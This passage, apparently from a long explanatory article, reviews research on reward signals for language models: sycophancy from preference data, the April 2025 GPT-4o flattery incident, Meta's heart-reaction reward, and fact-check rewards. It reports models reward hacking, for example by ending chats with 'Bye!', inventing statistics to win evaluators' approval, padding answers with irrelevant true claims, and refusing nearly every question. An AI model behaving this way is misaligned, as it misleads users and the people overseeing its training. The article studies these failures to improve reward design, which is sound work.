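However, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the example answers Yang and colleagues used in fine-tuning, so some of the sycophancy could have come indirectly from human ratings. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data also activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did, so there was pressure towards sycophancy even where scores didn't rise. The models were small, and they learned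 from preferences between pairs of answers, which may push a model less towards agreement than thumbs-up data from its own users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up data in an update to GPT-4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering and also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the harm, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

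OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, published on 2 May, says that the update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

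This is what the formula above would predict if the added signal favoured agreement. Suppose the main reward scores a correct answer 1.0 and an agreeable wrong one 0.8, while the thumbs signal scores them 1.0 and 1.5. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, wrong answers become rarer, because their combined reward is 0.87, compared with 1.0 for correct ones. If its weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the combined reward for wrong answers rises to 1.08 and they become more common.

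OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

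The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had used for training.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. Other plans included giving more weight to hands-on testing, letting some users opt in to early trials, and weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

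The case is strong evidence that ratings can look good while a model gets worse in ways its developer cares about. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data alone, because OpenAI changed several things together, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no figures for how much each change contributed. It also did not report whether the model made more factual errors.

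### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published numbers for a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active a week or two later slightly better than thumbs-up ratings did.

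Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message would get a heart, using a million messages, 10% of which had received one. They then tested whether the reward model could forecast how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. Across ten versions, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live A/B tests.

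The reward model predicted reactions impressively well, even though the correlation comes from only ten versions. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so the correlation was measured before anyone optimized against the reward model.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. They differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts.

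| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts were real but small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 and 128. The percentage increase for the moderate version is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

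The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The trained versions tried to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one exchange, a user kept typing gibberish and the aggressive version kept wishing them well and saying "Bye!" This is a clear case of reward hacking, because saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation doesn't help the user.

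According to the paper's introduction, training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in its results. It is hard to judge how much this matters because the helpfulness score, like other Bradley-Terry scores, has no natural zero, so a fall of 16% doesn't mean that the answers were 16% less helpful. There was a clear fall, however, and it was larger when hearts had more weight. The reward model for hearts also tended to give lower scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because users seldom give them hearts.

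None of these measures tests whether the answers were true. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They write that using the score alone would give too much weight to a narrow quality that is mainly positive tone. Their experiment supports this advice, although it doesn't include the factuality check.

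### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In a coding task, it had to write a program.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For code, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how their evaluators worked. The evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on a program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule matched the evaluators' verdicts better than the full set of tests did.

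Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience for the coding task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three settings, they approved more of the model's work after training, but its correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

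| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in the coding task. With the first reading reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were still making an effort, using the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions of the model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

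The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer, citing its made-up statistics as the reason. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

There is good reason to doubt that these findings came from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after 482. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

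The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to choose the same option, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper.

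They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%, even though the same general method had earlier seemed to teach a model to mislead people.

The critics go too far in stating that the missing text was entirely responsible. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passage had helped. But accuracy didn't fall, which it would have to do to count as reward hacking under the critics' own definition.

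Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models had limited information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. This is partly right, since nobody can read a 5,000-token passage properly in three minutes. But the human evaluators in the study could search the passage, which the reward models didn't have. The paper doesn't mention this difference or the shortened text.

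Chandna and colleagues had the resources to test only one of the three settings. The other reading reward has the same flaw, because that reward model wasn't given the passage either. The coding task is less badly affected. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense, unreadable code that confused the evaluators. Nobody has rerun that experiment without those limits.

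The critics also did not rerun the human study. Their critique leaves intact the finding that the original evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it changes the explanation. In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward couldn't detect it, so training could improve little except how convincing the model's arguments were. The 24-point rise is a fair illustration of what training on approval can do under those conditions, but a poor estimate of what happens when both the model and the reward model have the information they need.

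Those conditions can also arise outside faulty experiments. An assistant may answer a question about an obscure illness with a confident guess, and the user may rate it without knowing whether it is right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on ratings from annotators.

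## What happens when models are trained on fact-check scores

A reward based on fact-checking gives a model no credit for agreeing with a user's mistake. But a model can raise its factual precision without learning anything, either by leaving out claims it might get wrong or by adding claims that are safely true but have little to do with the question.

### Saying less

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, questions and passages to answer them from. They rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. They also tried adding a penalty, either for drifting from the starting model or for copying from the passages. The table gives the results in percent, except for word counts. A sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it from the question alone, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question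 about a song.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Score alone | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Score, drift penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Score, copying penalty | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

When trained on the fact-check score alone, the model wrote very little and copied most of it from the source passages. Copying is safe because a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it. The fact-check score rose by 12 points, while the score from a separate comparison with reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Each penalty limited the copying, but the model then refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences.

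Pham and colleagues address this by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the model wrote it itself, and it adds information that wasn't in the question. They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the trained models' full answers about the same as the untrained models' answers.

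The extreme form of saying less is to decline every question. KnowRL, the method whose published model declined 93% of SimpleQA questions, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

On this part of the reward, answering scores higher than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 60% sure does better by declining. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four of their runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of questions. Those runs either used the settings in the developers' released code or skipped a preliminary training stage. With that stage and the settings in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The incentive to refuse was the same in every run, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether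 a model learns to refuse nearly every question.

### Adding true but irrelevant claims

Chen and colleagues at Meta came across the other route in early experiments with VeriScore as a reward. When they asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then offered to explain immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

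Filler claims like these can also hide errors. If 16 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, its precision is 80%. Adding ten safe facts about a related subject raises precision to 87% (26 of 30), even though the four unsupported claims remain. Filler can inflate F1@K in the same way.

Subtracting a small fixed penalty for each claim doesn't solve the problem either. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward in which a correct claim scores 1 − ε and an incorrect one scores −ε, where ε is the penalty. This discourages guesses that have less than an ε chance of being right, but a filler claim that is certain to be true still scores 1 − ε.

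Amatya and colleagues saw similar answers when they retrained Meta's model. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it responded that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

These answers show that filler raises the reward, but it is less clear that training taught the model to produce it. Amatya and colleagues counted about 11% of the supported claims in the trained model's biographies as filler, compared with 12% for the untrained model. The figures for general requests were 25% and 20%. The training run was short, however, and a longer one might have increased the filler further.

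### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to block both routes. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, it is:

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and on the judge's preference. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

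Without the judge term, the two answers from the earlier F1@K example compare as follows:

| | 16 of 20 claims supported | 4 of 4 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 16/21 ≈ 0.76 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.76 + 0.1 × log 17 ≈ 1.05 | 0.80 + 0.1 × log 5 ≈ 0.96 |

The short answer scores higher when detail adds nothing to the score. The long answer overtakes it at about λ = 0.03 and is ahead at λ = 0.1. Because the detail term is logarithmic, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. At λ = 0.1, going from 4 supported claims to 16 adds 0.12 to the detail term, but another 12 add only 0.05.

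The extra 1 in the denominator also slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with four claims scores 0.80 and one with nineteen scores 0.95.

Neither of the first two terms would catch the Leon Wildes answer, so the reward depends on J to do so, which brings a preference judgement back into a score meant to measure facts. The judge is the untrained version of the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It generates its own answer and then picks the better of the two. It can detect an answer that is off the subject, but it may also favour length or polish, as other LLM judges do. At μ = 0.1, the judge's preference adds more to the score than two supported claims in an answer with 20 claims. A preferred answer with 14 supported claims scores 0.77, just above an answer with 16 that the judge didn't prefer.

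Chen and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the reward and tested each on six sets of fact-seeking questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
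| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The published headline result comes from the fourth row. The model's share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, it made 23% more supported claims, and its answers were at least as helpful, as judged by GPT-4o. The detail term did not affect this result because λ was 0.

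A developer who had only the fact-check figures would probably have chosen the model in the third row, which has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the untrained model. But it also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated both fact-check figures. The problem in these runs was irrelevance rather than brevity, since even the reward for precision alone increased the number of supported claims.

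The evidence for helpfulness is thinner than the evidence for precision. No people rated the answers, and all the test questions asked for facts, so the results don't show whether the model became worse at writing letters or giving advice. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and testing. They used different underlying models for each, but a weakness in the method could affect both.

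### One point or none

A second approach gives no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) call it Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. For each training question, they saved up to ten web pages. When the model writes an answer, a search picks the eight most relevant passages, and a larger model reads them together with the whole answer. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction between the passages and the answer, and 0 if it finds any.

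This check is more lenient than VeriScore in one way, because a claim passes unless the evidence contradicts it. It therefore doesn't penalise claims that the passages don't mention, whether they are obscure truths or inventions. An answer of "I don't know" also scores 1.

By itself, this reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with four claims earns the point 81% of the time, and one with 20 claims 36% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore add the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model.

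Right answers and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so the formula in the previous section implies that ideal training with this combination keeps the ratio between them and makes only wrong answers rarer. The model should therefore learn to decline mainly on questions it used to get wrong. Suppose it starts out answering one question correctly 60% of the time, answering wrongly 30% of the time, and declining 10% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers, it would be right 86% of the time and decline 14%. On a harder question, where it began with 5% right, 85% wrong and 10% declined, it would be right 33% of the time and decline 67%.

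The strength of the penalty matters. In one test, a weak penalty led to brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this.

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B. All columns are percentages except the last, which averages scores from ten tests of skills such as maths, coding and following instructions. AlpacaEval roughly approximates human preference by having an LLM judge compare a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with another model's.

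| Reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge's rating of quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The model trained on the binary reward wrote less, mostly by dropping incorrect claims. The number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

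On PopQA, a set of short questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The published rates imply that for every 100 questions, it gave about 18 right answers instead of 20, and 27 wrong ones instead of 71. Most users would welcome that trade-off. But the model hadn't learned new facts. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the original 20.2%.

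Two details complicate the comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues planned to stop training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so the steady scores partly reflect when they stopped. They also don't mention adding a judge term like Meta's to the VeriScore reward. Its poor AlpacaEval result fits Meta's finding that precision alone makes answers less helpful, and is weak evidence about Meta's full reward.

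Another team's results were less impressive. *Only Say What You Know* includes training runs with both rewards as comparisons for its own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the VeriScore reward raised F1@K from 61.5 to 68.0, and the binary reward raised it to 68.1. On Qwen3-8B, F1@K went from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and to 65.8 with the binary reward. These results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the starting model, although Qwen3-8B could have become more precise by saying less, which can leave F1@K unchanged.

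### FLAME and the cost of helpfulness

An earlier method, FLAME, uses fact-checks only for requests that call for facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began with a small study of biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Giving the model access to search raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But when they trained the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own, its score without search fell from 39.1 to 23.5. When they instead trained it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies, it scored 41.6.

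Their explanation is that the better biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. It couldn't learn all those facts from a few hundred examples, but it could learn to write as if it had. Training can therefore make a model less accurate even when every training example passes a fact-check.

The full method uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A classifier first separates requests that need a factual answer, such as a history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, the model itself writes the example answers, and the preference data include pairs in which one answer has higher factual precision than the other. For all requests, the preference data also include pairs based on how well an answer follows the instruction.

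FLAME raised FActScore on biographies to 47.9, from 42.3 with ordinary preference training. GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers on AlpacaEval 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness. A version trained only on factual pairs had a lower win rate, 40.8%.

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME at the same size. Accuracy improved again, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6, and the AlpacaEval win rate was only 37.7%. This counts against the claim that accuracy improved without making answers less helpful, but not conclusively. FLAME's developers hadn't released their code or reward models, and the original GPT-4 judge was no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes. They also trained each version only once.

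### Five methods on the same test

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME and four other methods: KnowRL, Meta's reward, FactAlign (which labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad) and FAITH (which estimates whether the model knows an answer and rewards it accordingly). None fully matched its published results. FactAlign's released model came closest, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than the model it started from. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with FactAlign's method but without some of the original data, its score fell.

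They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave all the versions the same questions, judges and fact-checker.

| Method | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
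| Meta's reward | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method made the model substantially more factual. The two higher SimpleQA scores came from guessing more. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of the questions, the one trained on Meta's reward declined 41%, and the one trained with FAITH declined none. FAITH's lead in biography precision is also misleading, because its average biography was three words long.

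Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards depended more on length, format or brevity than on factual accuracy. They scored the models' answers with the different methods' rewards. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. Meta's reward ranked the model trained with it first, but only because the other models' answers weren't in the required format. KnowRL's fact-checking term looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which didn't work for open-ended questions that have no matching page.

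The rewards are less clearly to blame for the short answers. FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to 3 in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate short example answers, and stayed at 3 after training on the reward. Reward training changed long-answer precision and F1@K by less than three points for every method. The rewards may have been poor, but they also had little effect on the models, so this was a weak test of what the rewards can do.

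Amatya and colleagues used much less training than the original experiments. For Meta's method, they ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points in their first run, compared with 21.2 in Meta's experiment. They acknowledge that, with about a tenth of the training, this was not a test of the method itself.

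The common test also put FLAME at a disadvantage. The method depends on a model learning from its own answers, but here the 8-billion-parameter model learned from answers written by Llama 2 70B, which is close to what Lin, Gao and colleagues had warned against. Each method had only one run, all on the same fairly small model, so another run or a larger model might give different results.

I would therefore treat the reproduction as strong evidence that these gains are fragile, but weak evidence that they were never real. It directly challenges FLAME's claim about helpfulness but doesn't overturn Meta's result, and two other teams found that training on VeriScore improved accuracy on at least some models. Developers who adopt one of these methods shouldn't assume they will get the published improvement until they have tested for it on their own model.

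### Using both scores

If each score can partly correct the other's faults, developers need a way to combine them. They can add the scores together, require an answer to pass the fact-check before counting its helpfulness rating, or choose which score to use based on the type of request.

The Great Wall answers show how the first two differ. In this invented example, the factual score is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and the predicted rating is a reward model's output converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The gate gives an answer its predicted rating only if the answer has no false claims.

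| Answer | Factual score | Predicted rating | Equal weights | 70% on rating | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but false | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Curt but true | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| True, with an explanation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.8 |

All three schemes rank the true answer with an explanation first, if the model writes one. If it writes only the other two answers, a weighted sum can give the false one a higher reward. The result depends on the weights, which are hard to set because a reward model's raw score has no natural unit. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed how adding a new signal can upset a balance that had seemed to work.

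A summed reward can still distinguish between answers when all of them contain mistakes. Meta's reward is one example. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another, from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and turn the important ones that pass into a checklist. During training, an answer earns points for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for claims that a separate model predicts are true. The total also includes a tenth of a preference reward model's score and a penalty for excessive length.

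The checklist weakens the incentive to add filler, because facts about immigration law wouldn't appear on a list about Leon Wildes. It doesn't remove that incentive, since true filler can still raise the average truthfulness of the claims. The checklist is also limited to facts that the starting model produced at least once.

A **gate** stops a pleasant tone from making up for a factual error. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrow gate that sets the reward to zero if a checker finds an invented reference or link. Developers can also build a gate by multiplying the scores, but the factual score then has to be 0 or 1. If they multiplied the fractions in the table, the warm false answer would get 0.36 and the curt true one 0.30, so the false answer would still score higher.

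*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding two scores with multiplying them on programming tasks. One score measures whether a program passes its tests, and the other measures whether it resembles human work. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference. On a number puzzle that the model could cheat at, adding still rewarded programs that passed the tests by cheating, while multiplying reduced their reward to zero once the second score detected the cheating. Checking a program is more reliable than checking an essay, so multiplying may work less well for factual answers.

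The main risk of a gate is that a good answer loses its whole reward if the checker wrongly rejects one claim, and VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances. The binary reward should reduce this problem because it looks only for contradictions, but it lets more made-up claims through. The model also learns nothing from questions where every answer fails the gate, because all the answers score zero.

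**Routing** limits fact-checking to requests that need facts, so a poem, for example, is not fact-checked. *STEP3-VL-10B* uses preference models for open-ended requests that have no ground truth, and *FLAME* adds its factual pairs only for requests that need facts. When Lin, Gao and colleagues used FLAME's factual pairs for every request in the preference stage, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while FActScore on biographies rose from 45.0 to 46.8. Routing seems to have protected helpfulness but slightly reduced accuracy.

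The classifier can make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues at Meta tried using a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from real chatbot conversations, but the results were so noisy that they generated artificial questions instead. More detailed classification isn't necessarily better. When Lin, Gao and colleagues also had a model decide which sentences within an answer needed checking, FActScore fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the model often chose wrongly.

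Routing also doesn't settle how to score answers to factual requests, which should be both true and useful. Lin, Gao and colleagues tried two methods. One kept factual pairs separate from helpfulness pairs, and the other ranked answers by a weighted sum of the two scores. The results were almost identical, with FActScores of 44.9 and 45.1 and win rates of 51.7% and 50.1%. Many replies also mix facts with advice, as the one about mortgages did, so a router that sends the whole reply to one score leaves part of it unchecked.
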